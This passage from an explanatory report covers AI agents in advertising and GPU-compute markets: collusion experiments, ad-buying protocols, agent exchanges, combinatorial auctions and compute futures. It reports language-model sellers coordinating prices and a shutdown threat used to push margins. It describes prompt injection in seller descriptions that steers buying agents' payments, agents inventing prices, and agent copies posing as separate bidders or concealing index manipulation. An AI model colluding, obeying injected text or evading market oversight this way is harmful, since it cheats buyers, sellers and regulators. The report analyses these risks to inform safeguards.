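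Pressure to make a profit had a much larger effect than messages. In a note, the chief executive told each seller that it would be "decommissioned" if it did not keep healthy profit margins. Prices rose to about $96 and stayed there even with an overseer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have refused to lower their prices, without colluding. A principal that gives its agents such instructions could get high prices from each of them separately.

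The choice of model also seemed to matter. In a separate set of sessions with mixed buyers, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture of the two, though these ranges also overlap. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their prices to secure a trade. This may reflect a different bargaining style, and it is little evidence of how newer models would behave.

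Agents acquiring compute would be buyers in such a market, and buyers collude to hold prices down. The experiment let only the sellers exchange messages, so it gives no direct evidence on whether AI buyers would collude.

### Low bids without collusion

A seller's revenue from first-price auctions can fall even if none of its customers are colluding. As described earlier, many advertisers judge their bidding platforms by return on investment, and this alone can lower bids.

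Suppose a view is worth $1 to an advertiser that is considering raising its bid from 25 to 50 cents. Its profit if it wins would fall from 75 to 50 cents, so a bidder that maximises profit should raise the bid if this makes it more than 1.5 times as likely to win. Its return would fall from 300% to 100%, so a bidder that maximises return should raise the bid only if this makes it more than three times as likely to win.

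*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* derives the competitive bids for both types. If values are spread evenly between $0 and $1 and the reserve price is 5 cents, an advertiser that values the view at $1 should bid as follows:

| Bidders | Bid to maximise profit | Bid to maximise return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $0.67 | $0.51 |
| 5 | $0.80 | $0.75 |
| 10 | $0.90 | $0.89 |

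With two bidders, the return-maximising bid is half as high, though the bidders neither coordinate nor expect punishment. Under second-price rules, both types bid their true value. Even if only one of the two bidders maximised return, moving from second-price to first-price rules would cut the seller's revenue by about 30%.

This result weakens any inference of collusion from low prices in a real first-price market, though it does not explain Banchio and Skrzypacz's price of 0.24, because their programs maximised profit. Some exchanges reported losses after changing format, and some researchers observed lower bids. But exchanges switched at different times, advertising budgets were changing anyway, and outsiders did not know the bidders' values or aims.

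An investigator with access to the software could more easily tell whether low bids result from collusion. An instruction to maximise return on spending is enough to explain why an AI agent bids low. A better test for collusion than looking for low bids would be to raise one program's bid, as Decarolis and colleagues did, and see whether the other programs respond in a way that makes the higher bid unprofitable.

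### From simulations to live auctions

Programs that learn to bid by trial and error need many auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the *New York Times* website alone could sell over 25 million advertising views a day, so a million auctions might take about an hour. If computing power were auctioned once an hour for one type of machine, a million rounds would take 114 years. A Q-learning program would have to learn in a simulation first, and the simulated bidders might behave differently from real ones.

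Language models may remove this barrier. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, language-model sellers coordinated their asking prices within 30 rounds, without earlier practice in that market. A slow compute auction is therefore probably less vulnerable to collusion by simple learning programs than by agents that already have a concept of collusion.

Many live auctions also have more bidders than the simulations, and the thresholds above rise quickly with each added bidder. However, only bidders competing for the same item count, and there may have been few of them in some of Amazon's old spot auctions.

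Live markets also change constantly. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* argues that if collusion does not appear in a stable simulation, it is unlikely to appear where demand and rivals keep changing. This is reasonable for the programs it tested, which had no memory of rivals' bids, but it applies less well to programs like those of Decarolis and colleagues, which did learn to keep bids low in a stable setting. Neither result indicates how those programs would cope with changing rivals.

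Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, whose work Banchio and Skrzypacz cite, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when the stations adopted automated pricing. These sellers see one another's prices and compete with the same neighbours every day, which makes collusion easier than in most auctions. The finding shows that the problem also occurs outside simulations, but a buyer of compute can infer little from it about how often to expect collusion.

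### What competition law prohibits

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements rather than high or low prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. As of 2026, neither fully covers tacit collusion. A firm may generally observe and respond to its rivals, even if everyone's prices end up alike.

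Under these rules, the experiments would probably lead to different outcomes:

- Two firms that separately install Q-learning programs and have no contact would be hard to prosecute, even if the price fell to 0.24. Neither firm agreed to anything.
- AI sellers that discuss prices in messages leave evidence of contact. The harder question is whether their principals are responsible if they neither asked for the messages nor knew about them.
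- Firms that give private data to a shared bidding service are closer to a conventional cartel, because they each have an arrangement with the same intermediary. The US claims over shared pricing software that an appeals court revived in 2026 are of this kind.

The law applies to buyers as well as sellers, and Article 101 mentions fixing purchase prices. But the harm may be harder to show, because competition law traditionally concentrates on consumer welfare, as CIRANO (2025), a Canadian research centre, notes. If AI buyers hold down the price of compute, the immediate loser is a cloud company, and some of the buyers' own customers may pay less. Over time, low prices could also discourage companies from building data centres.

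CIRANO also notes that complex pricing software can be hard to understand even when nobody is hiding anything. A Q-learning program leaves only a table of estimates, while a language model may leave written reasoning that mentions rivals' prices. That reasoning is easier to read, but it doesn't prove that the model's principal intended to collude.

Rules meant to make advertising fairer could make collusion easier. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires large advertising platforms to share data with advertisers, but Decarolis and colleagues say it doesn't specify exactly which data. In their simulations, the seller earned less when bidding programs with memory could see every bid. The US remedies against Google avoid some of this risk because they give the bid records to websites, which gain nothing from lower bids.

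## AI agents that buy advertising, and agent services sold by advertising-style auction

The bidding programs in those experiments only chose numbers. A language model can also read a request in plain English, compare offers and write to a seller, so advertising companies have begun to give such models more of the work that human ad buyers do. Researchers have also proposed markets in which AI agents buy work from one another. Agents already help plan campaigns with real budgets, but the evidence on agents that trade with other agents comes mostly from simulations.

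### Ordering a campaign in plain English

On 15 October 2025, six advertising technology companies, including Yahoo and PubMatic, launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a shared message format that lets a buyer's agent deal with any publisher's agent that uses it. According to Digiday's *WTF is Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)?*, AdCP builds on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

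DanAds' *The agentic adtech cheat sheet* gives the example of a plumber in Denver who has $8,000 to spend in the second half of October and wants homeowners to phone. Under AdCP's instructions for buying agents, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The plumber's agent sends this brief to a publisher's agent. In about a minute it gets a list of matching products, with their prices, their formats and the audiences they can reach.
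2. The agent compares the offers. A price may be a fixed amount per thousand views, a flat fee, or an auction with a minimum bid. If nothing suits, the agent can revise the brief and ask again.
3. The agent places an order that states the products, the budget and the dates, plus a bid for anything the publisher sells by auction.
4. It uploads the advertisements. The order and the advertisements may both have to wait for a person's approval, which can take days.
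5. While the campaign runs, the agent requests reports on views, clicks and spending. It can then change the budget, pause the campaign or tell the publisher how well the advertisements are working.

Revising a brief is a fairly weak form of negotiation, and it may put the buyer at a disadvantage. The publisher sees the plumber's whole $8,000 budget in the brief before naming a price, so it could put together an $8,000 offer. In a second-price auction, rival bids determine what the winner pays, regardless of its budget.

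Real-time bidding sells one view at a time, while an AdCP order covers a whole campaign. The two can run side by side. PPC Land reports that supporters call AdCP "a protocol for investing" and compare real-time bidding to day trading. A language model is too slow to bid on each view, but it can spend a minute choosing a campaign.

### Who approves the spending

In January 2026, PPC Land reported that advertising companies used language models to plan campaigns, set them up and report on them, but did not let them commit money. QuantumPath, which automates trading work, said its software could cut a two-hour job to ten minutes, but left buying decisions to people. Amazon's Ads Agent launched a campaign only after the advertiser approved it. Yahoo let advertisers give instructions to language models but kept conventional machine learning for the bids.

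PubMatic and the advertising agency Butler/Till described one campaign as "agentic" from end to end. A person wrote the brief, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude turned it into a plan, and PubMatic's software matched the plan to advertising space and audiences. Butler/Till's staff approved the final settings before launch.

Bidcliq, which offers a course on the subject, claims that two agents completed a purchase in October 2025 with no person passing messages between them, though someone may still have approved the order. In PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards*, an executive who had talked to publishers said no company was then forecasting any business through the protocol (AdCP).

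By the summer of 2026, agents had better technical access to budgets. The social network X let agents create campaigns and move money between campaigns, according to *Agentic Ad Buying via MCP*, an article by the agency Davies Meyer that recommends spending caps and approval thresholds. The Desk (2026) reports that a framework from IAB Tech Lab, the industry's main technical standards body, requires a person's approval outside set value limits, so an agent could make small purchases without asking. These sources don't give figures for how much agents have spent this way, so it is unclear how often principals allow it.

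Version 3.0 of AdCP includes an experimental spending control. The principal registers a plan with a total budget and can require a person to review every action. A separate "governance agent" checks each purchase against the plan, and participating sellers must run their own check before accepting an order. The remaining budget falls only when someone reports a purchase, so an agent that failed to report one could presumably commit the same money twice unless its account had a separate limit.

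A cap doesn't stop an agent from paying the wrong price. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* reports that earlier agents using IAB Tech Lab's framework could make up a price per thousand views when they lacked real data. The July 2026 version records where each price came from. It can also exclude sellers the principal has not approved, but this check is off by default.

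### Competing standards

IAB Tech Lab's framework, the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), extends the standards already used in real-time bidding. AdCP's founders instead built a parallel system for direct deals. Ari Paparo, an industry veteran, supported some uses of AdCP but had significant doubts about using it to buy advertising, according to PPC Land's *Industry expert questions AdCP media buying protocol for ad automation*.

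The dispute is also about control, because whoever governs a shared protocol may gain outsized influence over automated buying, according to PYMNTS's *Ad Industry Moves to Set Rules Before AI Agents Control Media Budgets*. For example, a rule requiring buyers to reveal their budgets could move money from advertisers to publishers. AdCP belongs to a new trade association that gives brands, agencies, publishers and technology companies equal voting weight, though most of the founding members were technology companies, according to Digiday.

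Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the large buying platform The Trade Desk differ in how far they support the competing frameworks, so an agent that uses only one framework may be unable to reach much of the market.

### From clicks to computing power

As described earlier, an agent could acquire compute indirectly by advertising a product and spending the proceeds on machines or more advertising. In this loop, each dollar spent on clicks brings back

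conversion rate × profit per sale ÷ cost per click

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a sale, and the profit per sale is what remains before advertising costs.

Suppose a click costs 50 cents, 2% of people who click buy, and the product sells for $40 at a 75% margin, which leaves $30 per sale. If an agent spends $1,000 on advertising, it gets 2,000 clicks and 40 sales, which leave $1,200 after product costs. After setting aside $1,000 for the next round of advertising, the agent has $200, enough to rent a GPU for 100 hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

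Fairly small changes turn the gain into a loss:

| Change | Sales | Money back from $1,000 | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $1,200 | +$200 |
| A click costs 80 cents | 25 | $750 | −$250 |
| Only 1.5% buy | 30 | $900 | −$100 |
| The margin is 50% | 40 | $800 | −$200 |

With the original conversion rate and margin, the loop loses money whenever a click costs more than 60 cents.

If the agent reinvested all its proceeds in advertising at the original rates, $1,000 would grow to about $6,200 in ten rounds. This is unlikely in practice, because the agent would run out of cheap clicks from interested people. If the second $1,000 bought clicks at 62.5 cents, it would bring back only $960. The agent would still have received $2,160 for $2,000 of spending, so a target for its average return would not stop it from making the second, loss-making purchase, as with the automated bidders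 described earlier.

The agent also has to know which sales the advertisements caused. Suppose 10 of the 40 customers would have bought anyway. The advertisements then caused only 30 sales, worth $900, and lost $100, while the agent's report shows a gain of $200. Tom Swierczewski of the agency Goodway Group said this kind of unreliable data was his main concern about letting language models buy advertising.

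Buying compute raises the agent's later income only if the machines improve the product or help the agent earn more in some other way. Otherwise they are just an expense, like running the agent itself.

No agent completed this loop alone in any of the campaigns described above. In Butler/Till's campaign, people wrote the brief and approved the spending, and nothing in PPC Land's account suggests that the agent had any revenue to rent machines with. Experiments in which agents run shops test the selling step separately.

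### How Agent Exchange scores and assigns work

Agent Exchange, an auction platform that Yang and colleagues modelled on real-time bidding, would let an agent buy finished work instead of renting machines. The bidders are hubs that each coordinate a team of agents, and they compete for a user's task instead of an advertising view. In an example about a trip to Beijing, one hub offers a luxury package for $5,500, well over the user's limit. The winning hub offers a $950 flight and a hotel at $600 a night.

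The exchange scores each offer on price, quality, time and risk, and the highest score wins. Yang and colleagues set the payment at the second-highest score plus a small increment, but they don't specify how to convert a score into money. One way is to express quality in dollars and subtract the price. Suppose hub A's work is worth $100 to the user and A asks $60, for a score of 40. Hub B's work is worth $90 and B asks $65, for a score of 25. Hub A wins and receives $75, the price at which its score would have equalled B's.

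As in other second-price auctions, A then gains nothing by misstating its costs. But if A convinces the exchange that its work is worth $110, it receives $85. The exchange would therefore have to check claims about quality. Yang and colleagues propose using standard tests, reviews by other agents and records of past work.

When too few hubs qualify, the exchange skips the auction and assigns the task to a suitable hub at a standard price based on past deals. The winning hub then has to choose a team of agents. It can compare teams by this formula:

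chance of success × value of the result − cost

A team with a 90% chance of producing a result worth $100 at a cost of $30 scores $60, so it beats a team with a 95% chance and a cost of $40, which scores $55.

Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the proceeds by Shapley value, which is each agent's average contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Suppose one agent could earn $40 alone, another could earn $20 alone, and together they earn $100. The first agent adds $40 if it joins first and $80 if it joins second, so it gets the average, $60. The other gets the remaining $40.

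The empirical test is small and gives little evidence about whether the auction would work. Yang and colleagues built ten agent profiles from descriptions of existing software tools and simulated five ways of assigning tasks to them. They ran each combination of task, market and method 30 times, for a total of 1,350 trials. The auction's average quality score was 0.934, compared with 0.929 for choosing agents at random and 0.938 or 0.939 for the other three methods.

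All ten agents had recorded success rates above 95%, and the simulation capped the chance of success at 95%, so every method had little room to do better. The paper describes the auction as the most robust method, but its table shows steadier results for two others. The degrees of freedom in its statistical test also imply 2,250 trials instead of 1,350.

The simulation also assumed that agents report their abilities honestly, which removes one of the main problems an auction has to solve. It measured ability partly by counting keywords in tool descriptions, so a seller in a real market could raise its score by adding those keywords.

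### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested language models as both buyers and sellers in a market. One version had 33 customer agents and 99 business agents, and a larger one had 100 and 300. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or contractors. Customer agents searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and decided which to pay, so this was ordinary bargaining rather than an auction.

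Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the usual price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who paid the usual $20 for a meal gained $20 if everything was right and lost $20 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they wanted.

When the customer agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search tool, longer lists of results led the agents to make worse choices. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned.

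Every model strongly favoured the first offer, choosing it 60–100% of the time. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses in a related test of search rankings, and if the offers in this test were also equally good, the customer lost nothing when the model took the first one. Favouring the first offer would be a mistake in a market where offers differ, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this bias helps explain why longer search results did so much harm.

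Businesses could also put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, which is text that the customer's model may mistake for instructions from its own operator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but the strongest injection raised average payments to the dishonest restaurant to 1.6 out of a possible 3. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, injections often led to every payment going to the dishonest restaurant.

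These are 2025 models, and newer ones may resist better. The dishonest businesses also used fixed texts, but real sellers could keep trying new ones until something worked. AdCP could expose buying agents to the same risk, because publishers' agents send them product descriptions in ordinary language.

### What a bias towards the first offer does to an auction

An auction is efficient if the work goes to the seller that can do it at the lowest cost for a given quality. Suppose a job is worth $30 to a buyer, and doing it would cost three equally good sellers $10, $14 and $20. If the buyer compares all offers, the seller with the $10 cost wins by asking just under $14. The buyer gains about $16 and the seller about $4, a total of $20.

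Now suppose the buyer's agent accepts the first offer below $30, and each seller is equally likely to answer first. The average cost of the job rises to about $14.67, so the total gain falls to $15.33, nearly a quarter less. The buyer loses much more than that, because once the sellers realise that the agent doesn't compare offers, each can ask almost $30, and the buyer gains almost nothing.

Sellers would also have a reason to spend money on answering faster instead of on better work or lower prices. If the $20 seller had the fastest connection, it could take every job, and the total gain would fall to $10 even before subtracting what it spent on speed.

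Manipulation causes a similar loss. A false claim of quality can move an expensive or incompetent seller to the top of the ranking, and honest sellers may have to exaggerate to compete.

An exchange can remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers until a deadline and ranking them with conventional software. A principal could also forbid its agent to pay before comparing, say, three offers. Neither rule would detect a false description, and software that counts keywords may be easier to fool than a language model.

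## GPU marketplaces and futures on computing power

An AI agent that needs computing power rather than finished work has to buy it in the GPU market. Most of that market has no exchange or public price, and large buyers and sellers negotiate in private. In 2026 several companies were trying to change this. Two were preparing an auction for GPU time, and some large financial exchanges were preparing futures, contracts that pay out according to the price of renting a GPU at a later date.

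### Private contracts and posted prices

A company that needs thousands of GPUs normally negotiates a long contract with a cloud provider. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes the chief operating officer of an AI company phoning Amazon or the GPU rental specialist CoreWeave to ask for a price.

Lenders like these contracts because nobody knows how long an AI chip will stay valuable. Nvidia argues that its chips can earn money for up to ten years, while some lenders assume three or four, according to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026). CoreWeave backed an $8.5 billion loan with payments that Meta had promised as well as with the GPUs.

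Smaller buyers can rent GPUs by the hour at a price the provider posts, or use a broker that collects spare capacity from several owners. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that the rented machines may lack the storage or network connections a job needs, and that a seller may take back promised capacity when a higher bidder appears. Auctions are rare, although the company Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had held one for GPU time in 2025.

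| How the GPU time is sold | Who sets the price | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Long private contract | Buyer and seller, by negotiation | Usually nothing |
| Broker | The broker and the two sides | The broker's offers |
| Hourly rental | The provider | The posted price, but not how many customers pay it |
| Auction | The bidders, above any reserve price | Whatever the operator publishes |

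According to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, renting an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, cost $8 an hour during the chip shortage of early 2024 and less than $2 in late 2025. By early October 2026 the price had risen by more than a third, to $2.77, while the newer B200 cost $5.86 an hour. The October figures come from Silicon Data, a company that compiles rental prices, and may cover slightly different kinds of deal from the earlier ones.

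An agent renting a few machines would see little more than the posted prices. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in the announcement by CME Group (2026) that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity without knowing which had the better deal. Even an agent that compares every posted price may therefore pay much more than a large customer of the same provider.

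### Bandwidth, cloud capacity and the problem of a standard unit

Exchanges work best when units are interchangeable, like barrels of the same grade of oil. But an hour on an H100 GPU is not a substitute for an hour on a B200, and even two H100s may differ in location, network and contract terms. According to the *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures exchanges, compute may not yet be standardised or heavily traded enough to support a normal futures market.

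Earlier attempts to trade similar services failed. In 1999, companies began trading internet bandwidth but struggled to agree on a standard unit because reliability and quality varied so much. That market collapsed along with its main backer, Enron, as Al Bayan recounts. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, later backed a marketplace for standard units of cloud capacity but closed it in 2016.

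GPU trading has one advantage over these markets. Nvidia makes most of the chips AI companies want, so an H100 in Texas is at least the same chip as an H100 in Norway. A benchmark also doesn't have to cover the whole market. West Texas Intermediate is a small share of the world's crude oil, yet traders use its price to value many other kinds. But Deutsche Börse defined a unit and still could not get customers and large providers to use its marketplace. GPU providers also have a reason to stay away because, as Salmon notes, private negotiation gives sellers extra pricing power.

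### Bidding for bundles

Auctionomics and OneChronos plan a combinatorial auction to avoid the need for a standard unit. Bidders would offer a price for a whole bundle and could list several bundles they would accept. Auctionomics is the company of Paul Milgrom, a Stanford economist who shared the 2020 Nobel prize for his work on auctions, and OneChronos runs an automated trading system for US shares.

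Bids on bundles are useful because many jobs need several machines in the same place at the same time. Suppose a job is worth $10 if it gets two machines tonight and nothing if it gets one. If the seller auctions the machines separately, a buyer that bids $5 for each might win only one and pay for a machine it can't use, so it may bid less or not bid at all. A single bid of $10 for the pair removes that risk.

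Time raises the same problem. For example, a provider might have one machine free for five hours. A researcher offers $20 for four hours in a row or $17 for any four hours, and another customer urgently needs the third hour and offers $6. Every run of four hours includes the third, so giving the researcher an unbroken run would shut out the other customer, and the accepted bids would total $20. If the researcher takes the other four hours instead, the total is $17 + $6 = $23, so the auction splits the job. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges each winner for the loss it causes the others, so the urgent customer would pay $3, because splitting the job made it worth $3 less to the researcher.

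Bidders can also name substitutes. Suppose a job needs either 100 hours on a B200 or 250 hours on an H100. At the October prices, it would cost $586 on the B200 and about $693 on the H100. If the H100's price stays the same, the B200 is cheaper until its price rises above about $6.93 an hour. A bid that includes both options lets the auction switch the buyer to the cheaper one, and if many buyers bid this way, a shortage of one chip will move some of them to the other. Google's internal auction similarly let teams accept capacity in either of two clusters.

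The drawback is that no bidder can price every possible bundle, since twenty lots can form more than a million of them. Salmon writes that such a market has become possible only with AI agents, which can turn a request in plain English into a detailed bid. This is probably an overstatement, since Google's teams described their bundles without AI in 2009. OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, describes the planned market as a place for future AI agents to trade.

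Buyers could also resell hours they no longer need. This makes it less risky to book too much, but an agent with spare money could buy hours only to resell them when somebody was desperate. It would have to sell them before the hours passed, so it could not hoard them indefinitely as it could metal.

In September 2025, Salmon reported hints from the founders of OneChronos that their marketplace would launch soon. In August 2026, the company was still seeking approval, according to Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*.

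### One buyer with two accounts

Combinatorial auctions can be vulnerable to false-name bidding, in which one bidder poses as several. In a simple case, buyers X and Y each want two lots, A and B, as a pair worth $10 to X and $8 to Y. If both bid honestly under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, X wins and pays $8, the value that Y loses.

Now Y opens a second account. One account offers $10 for lot A alone, and the other offers $10 for lot B alone. Together they offer $20, so they beat X's $10. The auction then works out what each account owes:

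1. Without Y's first account, the best possible total for everyone else would be $10, either from X's bid or from the second account's.
2. With the first account present, the second account still gets a lot for which it bid $10, and X gets nothing. Everyone else's total is again $10.
3. The first account therefore seems to cause no loss and pays nothing. The same calculation gives zero for the second account.

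| | Y uses one account | Y uses two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | X | Y |
| Seller's revenue | $8 | $0 |
| Y's gain | $0 | $8 |
| Value of the lots to the winner | $10 | $8 |

X loses because of the two bids together, but the rule calculates each account's payment separately, so each bid reduces the harm counted against the other account. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction of a single item, where a second account can only raise the price its owner pays.

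The trick also has risks for Y, because Y has to bid far more than the lots are worth to get them for nothing. If each account bids $6 instead of $10, each pays $4, and Y pays the full $8 that the pair is worth to it. If the accounts bid $10 but a third buyer offers $9 for lot A alone, Y's first account still wins but pays $9, which is more than the pair is worth to Y. False-name bidding is therefore most attractive to a buyer that can predict the other bids, perhaps because it has taken part in many similar auctions.

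People can also open several accounts, but each one takes time and usually needs another name and payment card. A program could do it much more easily if the seller asks only for an email address and a prepaid balance. Copies of one agent, each with its own budget, might then look like separate customers. The seller can't prevent this by treating similar software as one bidder, because unrelated people or companies may use the same AI model.

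There are several remedies, and all of them have a cost:

- The seller can verify the person or company behind every account. This takes time, discourages some small customers and requires them to hand over private information. It also fails if two real companies agree to bid as Y's accounts did.
- A reserve price of $4 per lot makes Y pay $8, which leaves it no profit. But a machine will stand idle if the best honest offer is $3.
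- The seller can offer the two lots only as a pair. X then wins for $8. If two other customers would each pay $9 for a single lot, however, the seller has thrown away the better outcome.
- The seller can charge the winners at least as much in total as any losing group offered. Y's accounts would then pay $10 for lots worth $8. Economists call this a core-selecting auction, and it is no longer truthful.

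The core-selecting auction isn't truthful, because a bidder can sometimes pay less by bidding below its value. Suppose Y's two accounts belong to two unrelated customers who value one lot each at $10. They have to pay $10 between them to beat X, or $5 each if they split it equally. If one of them bids only $3, it pays at most $3 and the other covers the rest. If both try this, their bids add up to $6 and X wins, although the lots are worth twice as much to them as to X.

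Neither Salmon nor Upstarts Media reports which payment rule OneChronos will use, so the example doesn't show that its auction has this weakness. Milgrom also declined to tell Upstarts Media exactly what unit the auction will sell.

### Futures on a month's rent

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price today for a later date. CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges in the United States, announced two such contracts in August 2026, one for the H100 chip and one for the B200. Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip, and its value depends on an index published by Silicon Data. Traders could take positions on prices up to three years ahead.

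Suppose an AI company plans to rent an H100 next month and buys a contract at $2.77 an hour, or about $2,022 for an average month of 730 hours. If the index then rises to $3.27, the contract pays the company 50 cents × 730 = $365, which covers the increase in its rent. If the index falls by 50 cents, the company loses $365 on the contract and saves about the same on rent. A provider with machines to rent out can sell contracts to protect itself against falling prices.

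The contract protects the company only to the extent that the index moves with the rent the company pays. If the company uses H200 chips, and their price rises by 80 cents while the H100 index rises by 50, its bill goes up by $584 and the contract pays only $365. Traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk. It is likely to be larger for compute than for oil because compute is sold in so many combinations of chip, place and contract.

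Compute is also unusual because it can't be stored. If gold for delivery in six months is much more expensive than gold today, a dealer can buy gold now, store it and promise to deliver it later. These trades keep the two prices close together. Without storage, the futures price of compute depends mainly on what traders expect rents to be, plus a payment for taking the risk. Chmiel cites a working paper which finds that long rental contracts may set an upper limit on futures prices, because somebody who rents a machine for a year already has the later months and can profit if futures become more expensive than that rent.

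The companies behind the planned contracts have chosen quite different indexes:

| Index | What it tracks | Where the futures would trade |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | Hourly on-demand rents for the H100 and B200 | CME |
| Ornn Compute Price Index | Recorded transactions for several types of GPU | Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) |
| NATIVX COIL | Computing and network capacity sold as digital tokens, adjusted for energy use | ICE |
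| Compute Desk | Private deals for reserved capacity on four types of Nvidia chip | A trading venue in Cyprus |

Most of these contracts settle in cash, so an agent that bought one would still have to find a provider with free GPUs. Architect Financial Markets, which is building another US exchange, plans to let traders swap futures positions for computing capacity. That would come closer to letting an agent reserve compute through a financial market.

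### Waiting for the CFTC

CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026. On 19 August, the CFTC published its request for comment, in which it asked whether such contracts could meet existing rules but proposed no new ones. US futures exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and they must monitor trading to prevent distorted prices.

The CFTC described GPU prices as the product of opaque private deals and noted that dominant companies might have enough power to manipulate them. Among other things, it asked how an exchange could stop a provider from manipulating an index (Mondaq, 2026) and whether a contract should depend on a price that the CFTC itself can't observe or verify.

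*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 100 responses. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, describes two of them. Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, warned that somebody would probably manipulate indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals, because these markets are small and cheap to influence. His company sells a rival index based on private deals for reserved capacity, so the warning also promotes its product. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without a US futures market, trading might move to scattered platforms or overseas.

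Both comments raise valid concerns. An index based on on-demand prices is easier for outsiders to check, but those prices may cover little trade, which would make the index easy to move. Private contracts cover much more compute, but their prices are hard to verify, so the public has to trust the company that collects them.

The launch did not go ahead in October. In September, the CFTC extended its review to 9 November because the contracts raised new and complex issues. On 4 November, CME agreed to wait another 60 days but asked that no other regulated exchange be allowed to list a similar contract in the meantime. According to 金融界, trading will therefore not start before 2027. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had already questioned why his company faced a long review when the prediction market Kalshi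 offered a similar product.

Trading has meanwhile become possible in Europe. On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026) announced that futures based on its indexes were available on a venue regulated in Cyprus. Only professional traders admitted as members may take part, so an AI agent would have to trade through one of them. The launch somewhat supports Andreessen Horowitz's warning, but the announcement includes no trading volumes, and a listed contract may attract very little trading.

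### Spending $10,000 to make $73,000

Futures create a new reason to distort GPU prices, because a trader can hold contracts covering far more compute than it buys. Suppose an index is the average price of 100,000 GPU-hours rented on one day, and a trader holds 1,000 contracts that gain value when the index rises. On the day that determines the final price, the trader rents 5,000 GPU-hours and pays $2 an hour more than it needs to:

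- The overpayment costs 5,000 × $2 = $10,000.
- It raises the average by $10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 cents.
- Each contract covers 730 hours, so the trader gains 1,000 × 730 × $0.10 = $73,000.

The trader makes $63,000 after subtracting the overpayment, assuming it can use or resell the GPU time. By the same arithmetic, overpaying is profitable with this kind of index whenever the trader's contracts cover more GPU-hours than the index does. Here the contracts cover 730,000 hours and the index covers 100,000.

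Averaging over a longer period makes this much harder. If the final price were the average of thirty such days, raising it by 10 cents would cost $300,000, and 1,000 contracts would bring in only $73,000. The trader would need more than 4,100 contracts to make a profit. An exchange can prevent a trader from holding that many by limiting the size of each trader's position, provided one trader can't hold several positions under different names.

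Using the median price instead of the average would also help, because a few very expensive rentals hardly affect it. But if every rental counted equally, a trader could still move the median by splitting its 5,000 hours into thousands of tiny rentals. The index compiler would have to give small rentals less weight or count each buyer's rentals together.

A trader may be able to avoid most of the cost by trading with itself. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand, according to 金融界. If one company rents GPUs to another with the same owner, the owner gets the extra $10,000 back. Index rules would have to exclude such deals, which requires knowing who owns both companies.

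A large provider could also influence the index by raising its posted price or holding back machines on the day that matters. If Amazon's software set most of its spot prices in early 2010, as Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues suspect, an index built on those prices would have let Amazon decide what the futures were worth. Conflicts of interest can also arise at the company that compiles the index. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group, and 金融界 reports that three of DRW's trading teams plan to take part in the market. Outsiders would want assurance that those teams don't see the price data early.

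No single organization would have all the evidence for any of this, because the futures exchange knows who holds contracts and the provider knows who rents GPUs. The CFTC asked whether the two could share information. If they don't, an expensive rental on the final day would look like an urgent order from an ordinary customer. An AI agent would make the rental harder to link to the futures trade, because its principal could have one copy rent the machines through a cloud account while another trades the futures through a broker.

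### Proving intent when an agent traded

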